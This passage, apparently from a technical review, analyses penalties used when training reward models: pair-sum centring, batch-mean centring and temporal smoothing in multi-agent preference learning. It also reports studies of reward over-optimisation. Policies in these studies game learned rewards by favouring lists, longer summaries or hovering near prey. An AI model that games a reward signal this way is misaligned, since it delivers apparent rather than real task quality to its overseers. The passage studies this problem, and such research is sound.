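| 50 | −50 | 100 | about 0 | 50 | 0 |

Rewards of 50 and −50 cost nothing under the pair-sum penalty. If A always wins, there is still no finite best margin.

Reward models seem to drift in the direction that this penalty doesn't restrict. In the unregularised training runs of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the rewards for preferred responses became more and more positive while those for rejected responses became more and more negative. If the two move apart at about the same speed, their sum stays near zero and so the pair-sum penalty stays small. Those runs don't test the pair-sum penalty, but they make it less likely that centring alone would have kept the rewards bounded.

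### Three responses in a chain

The margin is no longer free when one response wins one comparison and loses another. Take three responses to the same prompt, where A beats B and B beats C. The penalty is

λ × [(r(A) + r(B))² + (r(B) + r(C))²]

Both sums are zero only if A and C each have the reward −r(B), which makes their rewards equal. But the preferences require A's reward to be higher than B's, and B's to be higher than C's. No set of rewards can satisfy both conditions, so the best solution is a compromise between them.

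The size of the conflict comes from subtracting one sum from the other:

(r(A) + r(B)) − (r(B) + r(C)) = r(A) − r(C)

The two sums always differ by the gap between A and C. For a given gap, the smallest possible total penalty is λ/2 times the gap squared, reached when the sums are equal and opposite. So in a chain of three, a penalty meant only to fix the level becomes a penalty on the gap between the best response and the worst.

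If both preferences are certain, the problem is symmetrical and B's reward is 0. A's reward a then minimises log(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + λa², which gives the condition

σ(−a) = 2λa

At λ = 0.01 the solution is about 2.8, so C is at about −2.8 and the gap between A and C is about 5.6. The plain preference loss would let this gap grow without limit. Penalising the size of every reward gives exactly the same answer for this chain, although the two penalties treat an isolated pair completely differently. They agree here because B is at zero, which makes each pair's squared sum equal to its sum of squares.

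They part again when the preferences differ in strength. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and all of them prefer B to C. The penalty acts on the total gap from A to C, and the reward model can shorten that gap by reducing either margin. At the optimum, the predicted probability falls short of the true share by the same amount for both pairs:

0.6 − σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 − σ(r(B) − r(C)) = λ × (r(A) − r(C))

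A shortfall of a few percentage points matters little to a unanimous preference, but it can use up most of a 60% one.

| Share preferring A to B | Share preferring B to C | λ | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 2.82 | 0 | −2.82 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 1.18 | 0 | −1.18 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.76 | −2.54 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.48 | −1.24 |

In the last row, B has a higher reward than A even though most annotators preferred A, so best-of-n would choose B. The penalty on size at the same λ keeps A ahead, but only by 0.08. At the recommended λ of 0.01, the pair-sum penalty cuts A's lead from 0.41 to 0.26 and reverses the order only if the share preferring A to B is below about 53%. Reversing such a near-tie does little harm. EasyDeL's default of 0.1 is harder to defend on data with many comparisons per prompt.

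Whether the penalty limits margins at all depends on which responses people compared. If A beats both B and D, the reward model can put A at 50 and both losers at −50 without any penalty, and the same holds with more losers. The penalty limits margins only if some response appears as both a winner and a loser, as happens when B and D are also compared. A dataset with one pair for each prompt has no such overlaps, so the penalty can affect margins only indirectly, because a network gives similar responses similar scores across prompts. These calculations treat each response's reward as freely adjustable and assume training runs to the end, so a real reward model will match them only loosely.

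### What the ensemble experiments found

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference pairs.

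The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. For the largest size, accuracy on the summary task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on the responses that optimisation selects. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models from a different pretrained network gave them 2.35. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary only 26% of the time, against 43% for two with the same pretraining. Part of the score a reward model gives an unusual response therefore comes from the random seed of its pretraining, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal this.

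Ensembles of five reward models reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy. The best summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90.0% with five pretrained separately.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and made the failures easier to see. The next table gives the judge's average score for assistant policies trained on the smallest reward models. Each ensemble averages its members' scores, and a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

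| β | Single reward model | Five with shared pretraining | Five pretrained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The values in each column eventually fall, which indicates over-optimisation, but separate pretraining delays the fall and makes it smaller. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the separately pretrained ensemble was still improving at β = 0.01, the weakest KL penalty tried. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, was not trained on those data and measured more over-optimisation.

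Some errors persisted in every ensemble because all its members made them. In the preference data, about 8% of the assistant answers were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

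Researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one whose members share a single network and differ only in their final layer. But members that share a network lack the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### No test of the centring term itself

None of these gains is evidence for the pair-sum penalty, because Eisenstein and colleagues used it with λ = 0.01 for both preference tasks and report no run without it. The single reward models also had this penalty, and the policy trained on one of them still fell from 1.43 to −0.35 as the KL penalty weakened. The pair-sum penalty did not prevent over-optimisation there, but without a comparison it is unclear whether it made the fall smaller or larger.

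No published experiment appears to train policies on reward models with and without this penalty and compare the policies' true quality. Hugging Face's documentation reports no results of its own for the setting and refers readers to the code change that introduced it.

Theory gives little reason to expect a large effect on a policy trained with a single reward model. Centring removes a constant that affects neither best-of-n's choice nor the ideal policy under a KL penalty. It also can't correct the reward models' error of scoring a list above an equally good answer in prose, because shifting both rewards by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. Any benefit would have to come from compressing margins in overlapping comparisons, or from steadier reinforcement learning when rewards stay near zero.

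## Penalising the mean reward of a training batch

The pair-sum penalty pulls the midpoint of every pair to zero. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, pull only the average of a whole training batch to zero, yet they claim much more for it: reward models that cope better with unfamiliar text, and policies that keep improving for longer. For a batch of B preference pairs, the loss becomes

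loss = average of −log σ(m) + λ × (average of all 2B rewards)²

The new term is called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. Most of the experiments use λ = 0.001 and batches of 128 pairs. The experiments are more convincing than the accompanying explanation.

### Hidden states that move apart

A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The reward model multiplies the last hidden state by a list of weights w and adds up the results to get the reward. In geometric terms,

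r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them.

Hong and colleagues investigated which of these quantities makes the margins keep growing. They rule out the norm of w, which starts near 1 and stayed there in all four of the small reward models they checked, so the growth has to come from the hidden states. In plain Bradley-Terry training of two models with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses kept growing, and it varied more and more from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the problem is excessive spread in the norms of the hidden states. They draw on earlier work by Wei and colleagues on classifiers whose raw outputs grow until the classifier becomes overconfident.

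The step from distances to norms is doubtful. Two hidden states with the same norm can lie far apart if they point in different directions. If both norms are 180, an angle of just under 10 degrees puts the states 30 apart. Hong and colleagues plot norms between about 174 and 186 for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. At a fixed angle, moving from one end of that range to the other changes a reward by only 7%, say from 3.0 to 3.2. In the Llama model of the same size, the norms vary by about 2%. Nearly all the difference between a high reward and a low one must come from the angle, so the spread of norms may be a symptom of overfitting, but it can't directly make rewards extreme.

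Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model's accuracy rises on its training data and similar data but stalls or falls on unfamiliar prompts and responses. This is reward-model overfitting, since no policy is involved.

### Four tests with a gold model

To measure overfitting, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. They took two responses for each of 51,200 prompts and marked the one that ArmoRM scored higher as preferred. They trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on these pairs, using four random seeds for each.

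The easiest test uses the two leftover responses to each training prompt. The other three use new prompts, responses from four language models that did not contribute to the training data, or both. These tests have four responses per prompt, so Hong and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as ArmoRM minus the share it orders the opposite way. A τ of 0.6 means that the two agree on 80% of pairs. Each cell below gives the result for the plain reward model, then the penalised one.

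| Reward model | Familiar prompts and response models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New response models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 81.3% → 81.3% | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 84.2% → 84.2% | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 84.8% → 84.9% | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
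| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85.0% → 85.4% | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

The penalised model did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons and narrowly lost the other, but the gains were small. With new prompts and new response models, the largest gain was in the larger Qwen model's agreement with ArmoRM, which rose from 79.4% of pairs to 80.5%. The smaller Qwen model gained almost nothing. In both families the larger model benefited more, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty matters more for larger models, but they tested only two sizes in each family.

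The penalty also did little to stop agreement from falling when responses come from unfamiliar models, which is the clearest problem in the tests. On new prompts, this change in responses lowers τ by 0.118 for the larger Qwen model without the penalty and by 0.110 with it. For the larger Llama model, the drop is about 0.07 with or without the penalty. If overfitting means a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, the penalty left the gap mostly unchanged and raised agreement a little on both kinds of data.

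Hong and colleagues compared the penalty with three other changes to the loss:

- Dividing the margin by √(r(A)² + r(B)²), which removes the scale of the rewards altogether. The resulting ratio can't exceed √2, so the predicted probability never passes about 80%. This gave the worst result in every test.
- A hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches a set size. It beat the plain loss on responses from unfamiliar models for both Llama models and for neither Qwen model.
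- Two extra terms that push every preferred response above zero and every rejected one below it. Hong and colleagues predicted that this would widen the hidden-state spread and do worse than the plain loss, and it did worse in all 16 comparisons.

The correct prediction supports the view that extra pressure on margins does harm. The hinge result fits that view less well. A hinge acts directly on the margin, so it should have been among the best remedies if unchecked margin growth were the main cause of overfitting, but it never beat the batch-mean penalty.

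### A policy that keeps improving

Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each version of the larger Qwen reward model. This comparison is the most important one for the case for squared penalties. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. They scored the policy at intervals with ArmoRM, which they did not use in training.

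The gold score from ArmoRM rose quickly for both policies during the first half of training. In the second half, it stalled for the policy trained on the plain reward model and kept rising for the other. The learned reward rose throughout both runs, so the plain run is a case of over-optimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues, though a mild one because the gold score did not fall.

The difference is modest. In the second half, both curves lie between 0.85 and 1 on a normalised gold scale. There is only one curve for each reward model, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Hong and colleagues compare the gold scores at equal numbers of training steps, but the policy trained on the plain reward model moved somewhat further from its starting point, to a KL divergence of about 17 against about 15. This gap could account for some of the difference in gold scores.

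### Hard and easy comparisons

For a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on a public set of high-quality preference pairs. They had no gold model for these data, so they used the benchmark from *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a reward model prefers correct content or attractive presentation. Each prompt has a good and a bad response. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a language model rewrites both into plainer versions, so each exists as a short answer, a detailed answer in plain text and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A comparison is hard if the bad response has the richer style, normal if the styles match and easy if the good response has the richer style.

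| λ | Hard accuracy | Normal accuracy | Easy accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The plain reward model scores slightly below chance on the hard comparisons because it chooses the better-presented answer more often than the better one. As λ rises to 0.01, accuracy increases by about 8 points on the hard comparisons and falls by 6.5 on the easy ones, while the overall score does not change.

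We would expect this if the penalty reduced the weight the reward model gives to style without making it better at scoring content. Suppose a reward is a score for content plus a bonus for richer style, and the differences in content scores follow a normal distribution. The hard and easy accuracies then imply a style bonus of about 0.63 standard deviations at λ = 0 and 0.38 at λ = 0.01, a reduction of about 40%. The good response's average lead on content falls slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. If the reward model had become better at scoring content, its accuracy on the normal comparisons would also have risen, but it fell slightly.

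Losing easy accuracy to gain hard accuracy may still be worthwhile. In *RM-Bench*, reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat prompts produced policies that did better when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting. Hong and colleagues add that easy accuracy barely correlates with policy performance. They describe the result as a gain of over 5% on complex tasks, which is true of the hard comparisons but omits the matching loss on the easy ones. For policy training they chose λ = 0.001 as a compromise.

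The λ = 0 row is not a clean baseline, because Hong and colleagues didn't train that model. They used the official checkpoint from Skywork, the group that released the preference data. Skywork built it on the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Hong and colleagues seem to have started their penalised models from the base version and done their own fine-tuning. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that a different base model can improve performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. Comparing the three penalised models with each other is fairer. Between λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, hard accuracy still rises by 7.8 points while easy accuracy falls by 5.5, so the trade-off does seem to come from the penalty.

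The Skywork checkpoint was also the plain reward model in the last policy experiment. Hong and colleagues trained another small Qwen policy, once against this model and once against the penalised one, then evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with reference answers and a correction removes the advantage of length. The win rate was 2.6% before reinforcement learning, 8.41% with the plain reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The "7% increase in win rate" in the abstract is the relative gain between the last two figures. The absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points, too small to be strong evidence from a single run.

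The change in length is far larger. Reinforcement learning made answers 40% shorter with the penalised reward model and 3% shorter with the plain one. This fits the penalised model's weaker preference for rich style on RM-Bench, and getting the same win rate from much shorter answers is useful. The result doesn't show that the penalty stopped a policy from exploiting length, because the policy trained on the plain reward model hadn't made its answers longer. The two reward models also had different starting points, which could account for part of the difference.

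### What the printed formula penalises

Write s for the sum of the two rewards in a pair. The mean reward of a batch is half the average of s, so the penalty is a quarter of that average squared. The average of B randomly chosen values has a variance of Var(s)/B, and the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. Over random batches, the expected penalty is therefore

(mean of s)² / 4 + Var(s) / 4B

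This expression doesn't contain the margin, so the penalty doesn't constrain it directly, just as the pair-sum penalty doesn't for an isolated pair. Nor does it limit margins indirectly through responses that appear in several comparisons, because each training prompt in the UltraFeedback experiments had only one pair, and the batch-mean penalty hardly restrains individual pair sums anyway. With B = 128 and λ = 0.001, the variance of the pair sums has a weight of about 0.000002, some 5,000 times less than under the pair-sum penalty at its recommended setting. The penalty's remaining effect is to weakly constrain a single constant shared by the whole dataset, which subtracting the average score after training also removes.

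Hong and colleagues explain the penalty as a restraint on outliers. In the conference abstract they describe it as constraining rewards of abnormally large magnitude, and in the lay summary of *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* they credit it with preventing "extreme scoring". In the May 2025 preprint they argue from a derivative that the penalty pulls on each response in proportion to that response's own reward, and so pulls hardest on extreme rewards. But the derivative of the formula they print is proportional to the mean reward of the batch and is the same for every response in it.

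A batch of two pairs shows the difference. The rewards are 6 and −2 in one pair and 1 and −1 in the other, so their mean is 1. The table lists the pull on each reward before multiplying by λ.

| Reward | Pull under the printed formula | Pull under the derivative that Hong and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 down | 3 down |
| −2 | 0.5 down | 1 up |
| 1 | 0.5 down | 0.5 down |
| −1 | 0.5 down | 0.5 up |

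The printed formula lowers all four rewards by the same amount, which moves −2 and −1 further from zero and leaves both margins unchanged. The derivative that Hong and colleagues give pulls every reward towards zero and shrinks both margins. It is the correct derivative of a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards, which Dai and colleagues used as a penalty on size in *Safe RLHF*.

In the policy experiment with the Qwen reward models, the penalised model's rewards look more shifted down than shrunk. The average learned reward rose from about 1 to 3 with the plain model and from about −0.75 to 1 with the penalised one, so the penalised rewards were roughly 2 lower but rose by nearly the same amount.

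### The best reply

A shared constant can't explain the measurements. It cancels on RM-Bench and in RLOO, because both compare responses to the same prompt, yet hard accuracy rose steadily with λ.

They also measured the norms of the hidden states directly. In both 3-billion-parameter models, the norms were much less spread out with the penalty than without it, and they covered a similar range on the training data and all four tests. Without the penalty, the range shifted from one dataset to another. A derivation that treats each reward as freely adjustable can't rule out such an effect, because all the rewards come from one network and penalising their mean changes the weights they share.

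The penalty may help by keeping the average reward near zero. When the average is −8, making a hidden state 5% longer without changing its direction lowers a typical reward by 0.4. When the average is near zero, the same change has almost no effect on a typical reward. Centring would then stop accidental differences in norm from affecting the scores. In the experiment with 8 billion parameters, the average reward during policy training ran between about −11 and −5 for the Skywork checkpoint and stayed between −1 and 1 for the penalised model. This explanation is a conjecture. If it were right, the pair-sum penalty should help at least as much, because it centres rewards more strictly. But *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model that also handles images, tested that penalty with λ from 0 to 0.1 and left it out of the default recipe.

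The weaker preference for style could have another cause. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the Bradley-Terry gradient into the prediction error and the distance between the two responses' hidden states. When two pairs have the same prediction error, the pair whose responses look more different gets the stronger update, so a difference in style can outweigh a subtle difference in correctness. If the penalty kept these distances from growing, subtle differences would have more influence and hard accuracy would rise. Hong and colleagues tracked the distances only under the plain loss, so it is still unknown whether the penalty reduces them.

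A third possibility is that the experiments used a different formula from the printed one. Hong and colleagues state the batch size across all processors. If each processor squared the mean of its own share, B would be much smaller and the variance term much larger. With one pair per processor, the penalty would be the pair-sum penalty with a quarter of the coefficient. If the code averaged the squares of the rewards, in line with the published derivative, it would penalise the size of the rewards. A pair in which the same response always wins would then have a best margin of about 5.8 at λ = 0.001, low enough to restrain the most extreme margins in a long training run. Hong and colleagues have released their code, so anyone reusing the method should check how it computes the term before copying the formula.

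## Penalising jumps in reward between successive time steps

The pair-sum and batch-mean penalties settle the level of the rewards, which preference data leave open. When an agent receives a reward at every step, the data also leave open when in the episode the reward arrives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by penalising the change in reward from each step to the next. They train teams of agents in simulated games, using comparisons between whole episodes. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the loss is

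loss = average of −log σ(m) + (λ / Var(r)) × average over episodes of the sum of (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)²

Here m is the preferred episode's total reward minus the rejected episode's, and Var(r) is the variance of the rewards over the training data. Zhang and colleagues write α for λ. They call the second term a mean squared error, but their formula sums an episode's squared jumps instead of averaging them. In a game with episodes of equal length, this difference only rescales λ.

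### The same total at different times

Suppose an episode has a total reward of 5. The preference loss depends only on episode totals, so the reward model can distribute the 5 across the steps in any way. The table gives the sum of squared jumps for four such distributions, before dividing by the variance.

| Where the reward of 5 goes | Sum of squared jumps |
|---|---|
| All on one step in the middle | 50 |
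| All on the last step | 25 |
| Over five steps in the middle, in the ratio 1:2:3:2:1 | 1.9 |
| Evenly over the whole episode | 0 |

A spike in the middle has a penalty of 50 because the reward jumps up by 5 and then down by 5, and each jump adds 25. The preference loss is the same in all four rows, so the even spread has the lowest total loss because its penalty is lowest. A spike on the last step has only one jump, so its penalty is 25. This is slightly awkward, because Zhang and colleagues specifically want to stop the reward model from piling up reward on the final step.

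A real reward model has less freedom than the table suggests. One network scores every episode, so comparing many episodes gives some information about timing. If the agents reach their goal early in some winning episodes and late in others, a reward for reaching the goal fits all of those labels, while a reward for step 12 doesn't.

Dividing by the variance makes the penalty independent of the rewards' scale. Doubling every reward quadruples both the squared jumps and the variance, so shrinking all the rewards doesn't lower the penalty. However, Zhang and colleagues treat the variance as a constant when they compute each update, so the update still pulls neighbouring rewards together in absolute terms. This can shrink the rewards as a side effect.

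Like the pair-sum penalty on an isolated pair, this penalty sets no firm limit on the margin. If every step of the winning episode has a reward of 50 and every step of the losing one has −50, neither episode contains a jump, so the penalty is zero.

### What the penalty is for

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The first is that reinforcement learning works poorly when reward is rare, because the agent gets no feedback on most of its steps. The penalty spreads the reward out, so the agent gets feedback throughout.

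*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides some support for this. It learns to divide a known reward for a whole episode among steps and agents. Penalising the variance of the divided rewards led to the best policies, and penalising their squared size came close. Penalising their absolute value, which encourages concentrating the reward on a few steps, hindered learning. Shuffling the steps of an episode changes neither the variance of its rewards nor their squared size, so these results favour spreading reward out but don't test whether it needs to be smooth over time.

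The second reason is that the reward model may rely on irrelevant features. Expert teams often begin an episode with a fixed pattern, such as a particular exchange of signals. A reward model can learn to recognise experts by this opening and reward it regardless of how well the team then plays. Rewarding only the first few steps creates a jump in reward, which the penalty discourages.

The penalty discourages a reward model from relying on brief shortcuts, but it may encourage reliance on lasting ones. If experts move in a recognisable style throughout the episode, a constant reward for that style predicts the labels just as well and incurs no penalty. A reward for real achievements usually does incur one, because achievements tend to happen at particular moments.

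Neither reason is about over-optimisation in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues handle that with a separate pessimism term. They train an imitation model to estimate how likely the agents in the data were to take each action, then train the policy on

standardised learned reward + β × log(estimated probability of the action)

An action that was rare in the data gets a large deduction, up to 10 per step. The term works much like a KL penalty with the recorded behaviour as its reference, and β again sets its strength.

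### Policies trained with and without it

Zhang and colleagues tested the smoothing penalty on four games:

- In Spread, agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding.
- In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent can identify, so they have to communicate.
- In Tag, three predators chase one prey.
- In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes.

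Zhang and colleagues sampled artificial preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model, using each game's true returns (total rewards). They trained the policies on recorded episodes, without any new play. The data for this comparison came in equal parts from expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, weaker teams and agents acting at random. The table shows true returns over ten random seeds, and higher is better in every game.

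| Game | Without the penalty | With the penalty | β with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −22.21 ± 0.72 | −20.82 ± 0.53 | 1 |
| Reference | −21.86 ± 0.73 | −18.89 ± 0.78 | 1 |
| Tag | 30.77 ± 0.57 | 28.88 ± 1.02 | 10 |
| Overcooked | 240 ± 0 | 238.89 ± 3.50 | 10 |

The penalty helped in Spread and Reference, hurt in Tag and made no clear difference in Overcooked. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the gain in Spread and the loss in Tag are each about five standard errors, and the gain in Reference is nearly nine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a suitable λ "can improve performance", which is true for Spread and Reference.

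They don't state which β they used without the penalty, though the description of the results implies the same values as in the last column. This omission matters only for the gain in Spread. With β at 0 or 0.1, the penalised policy scored −22.56 or −22.03 in Spread, much the same as the unpenalised −22.21. In Reference, the penalised policy scored between −19.69 and −18.33 for every β from 0 to 100, so it beat the unpenalised policy at any of these settings. In Tag, it never scored above 29.53, so it lost at any setting.

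The β values are still most likely the same. The Tag policy scored only 10.96 with the penalty and β = 1, so an unpenalised score of 30.77 at such a low β would be surprising.

The choice of λ also favours the penalty in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues say they used the optimal λ for each β, and a method reported at the best of several settings has an advantage over one with a single setting. Elsewhere they list λ = 1 for the first three games and 0.001 for Overcooked. In another set of runs on the same kind of data, the penalised policy scored −21.16 in Spread, which would cut the gain there from 1.4 points to about 1.

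Pessimism had a far larger effect than smoothing in the other two games. Raising β from 0 to 10 lifted the penalised policy's return from 4 to 29 in Tag and from 0 to 239 in Overcooked. At β = 10, any action with an estimated probability below 37% gets the full deduction of 10, which is large compared with a typical standardised reward. The policy therefore has to stay close to common behaviour in the data, and the learned reward influences it less. This may be why smoothing helped in the two games with β = 1 but not in Tag and Overcooked, which used β = 10. The experiment can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate the effect of β from the effect of the game.

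The variety of the data also mattered more than the penalty. In Reference, a penalised policy trained on the mixed data scored −18.89, while one trained only on expert episodes scored −28.97. This 10-point gap is more than three times the gain from smoothing. Zhang and colleagues recognise that more varied data can solve the same problems, and recommend the penalty partly because such data can be expensive to collect.

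### The cost in preference loss

Zhang and colleagues also measured the preference loss of reward models trained with different values of λ, in every game except Overcooked.

| λ | Spread | Tag | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.465 | 0.358 |
| 0.001 | 0.345 | 0.431 | 0.356 |
| 0.01 | 0.347 | 0.440 | 0.362 |
| 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.455 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.484 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.531 | 0.434 |
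| 100 | 0.460 | 0.603 | 0.508 |
| 1,000 | 0.603 | 0.676 | 0.623 |

The loss is lowest at λ = 0.001 in all three games and then rises steadily. At the default of λ = 1, it is higher than the unpenalised loss by 3% in Spread, 4% in Tag and 10% in Reference. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so at λ = 1,000 the model for Tag has learned almost nothing about the preferences.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dip at small λ occurs because the penalty keeps the reward model from relying on shortcuts. That is doubtful if the figures come from the training data, as they appear to. A shortcut that predicts the training labels lowers the training loss, so removing it should raise the loss. Nor can adding a penalty lower the best preference loss a network could reach on those data. If the loss fell, training without the penalty stopped short of that best, and a little smoothing made the optimisation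 easier. Only the dip in Tag is large enough to matter much, and Zhang and colleagues give no error ranges.

Preference loss was a poor predictor of policy performance. Reference was the game with the largest proportional rise in loss at λ = 1, and also the one where the penalty helped the policy most. Someone choosing λ by preference loss alone would have picked 0.001, but there are no policy results at that value for these three games.

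### When the true reward is a spike

In Tag, the predators receive reward only at the moment they catch the prey. The correct reward function is therefore a spike, which incurs the largest penalty of the shapes in the first table. The penalty pushes the reward model to move part of the reward to the steps around the catch.

A reward for getting close usefully guides the predators towards the prey before they have learned to catch it, but it also rewards them for getting close without a catch. In the 1:2:3:2:1 placement from the first table, a catch is worth 5 in total and the step just before it is worth 1.11. If the reward depends only on how close the predators are, a team that hovers one step short of a catch for ten steps receives 11.1, more than it would get for two catches. The true reward for hovering is zero, so in this case a penalty meant to make the reward easier to learn from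 has created a new way to exploit it.

Reward on the steps after a catch is useless as guidance, since the catch is already over. The reward model for Tag can assign such rewards because it is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

The 6% lower return in Tag fits this account, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the predators behaved, so hovering is only a possible explanation. The gains in Spread and Reference also fit, because agents in those games approach their landmarks gradually, so a reward that changes gradually is closer to the true reward.

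Zhang and colleagues also standardised the learned and true rewards and compared them step by step. They report mean squared differences, which can be converted into correlations because two standardised series with correlation ρ have a mean squared difference of 2 − 2ρ. On the mixed data, the correlation is 0.78 in Spread, 0.41 in Reference, 0.27 in Tag and about zero in Overcooked. They give no matching figures for unpenalised reward models, so it is unclear whether smoothing made the timing of the learned rewards more or less accurate.

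The policy in Overcooked scored almost the maximum seen in any run, even though the figure for that environment looks alarming. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward for cooking a dish and a reward for serving it lead to nearly the same total, because a team has to do both to score. The two rewards produce the same preferences and similar incentives, even though they arrive at different steps. Wrong timing does the most harm when an agent can collect the misplaced reward without completing the task, as with hovering in Tag.

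### Later versions of the penalty

Later projects have used similar penalties on learned step rewards without isolating their effect. Nayak and colleagues, in a robot-navigation study, always paired the jump penalty with a penalty on the size of the rewards. Their version constrains the timing of rewards slightly more, because they multiply each reward by 0.9 for every earlier step in the clip before adding up the total. A reward of 5 adds 5 to a clip's score on the first step but about 0.6 on the twenty-first.

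*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) penalises the mean squared jump in reward without dividing it by the variance. Its method, LEOPARD, learns from preferences and from examples of good and bad behaviour, and alternates between training the reward model and training the agent. People or simulated judges would compare fragments of 16 or 32 steps, but the penalty covers full episodes, including the agent's own recent ones. It therefore smooths the reward on behaviour that nobody has labelled, even as the policy changes.

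Brown and colleagues say that the smoothing worked well in practice but report no run without it. Their Cliff Walking task would have made a good test because its true reward contains very large jumps. The reward is normally −1 per step, but it is −100 for a fall and +5 for each step spent at the goal. With preferences alone, LEOPARD scored −252 over 250 steps, about what an agent would get by never reaching the goal and hardly ever falling. With good and bad examples instead of preferences, it scored 883. Smoothing may have caused the failure by blurring the reward at the goal, but a lack of information in the preferences could equally explain it.

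*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), which trains robot boats to play capture-the-flag, penalises the absolute size of changes in reward instead of the square. Under a squared penalty, a rise of 5 is penalised by 25 if it happens in one step and by 5 if it happens in five equal steps. Under an absolute penalty, it is penalised by 5 either way. The absolute penalty therefore discourages abrupt, lasting changes less, such as when one team gains an advantage. *SPLASH!* also penalises changes in the slope, which again makes the total penalty larger for sudden rises than for gradual ones.

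### Other ways to settle the timing

Smoothing uses an assumption to make up for missing information about when things went well. The alternative is to collect more of that information or use more of what is available. Comparing shorter clips does this directly, since a label on a 16-step clip leaves only 16 steps among which the reward can be shifted. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) collects preferences over segments for each agent separately, and its loss has no smoothing term. Its regulariser instead acts when a segment that looks better for one agent lowers the whole team's estimated return.

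Crowley and colleagues argue that in long tasks, two short clips may show different parts of the task, such as attacking and defending, so comparing them makes little sense. They compare full games instead and get information about timing from the results. The final state of a won game should have a higher reward than any starting state, and the final state of a lost game a lower one. The method needs only a record of who won, and it lets the reward fall when a team loses its advantage.

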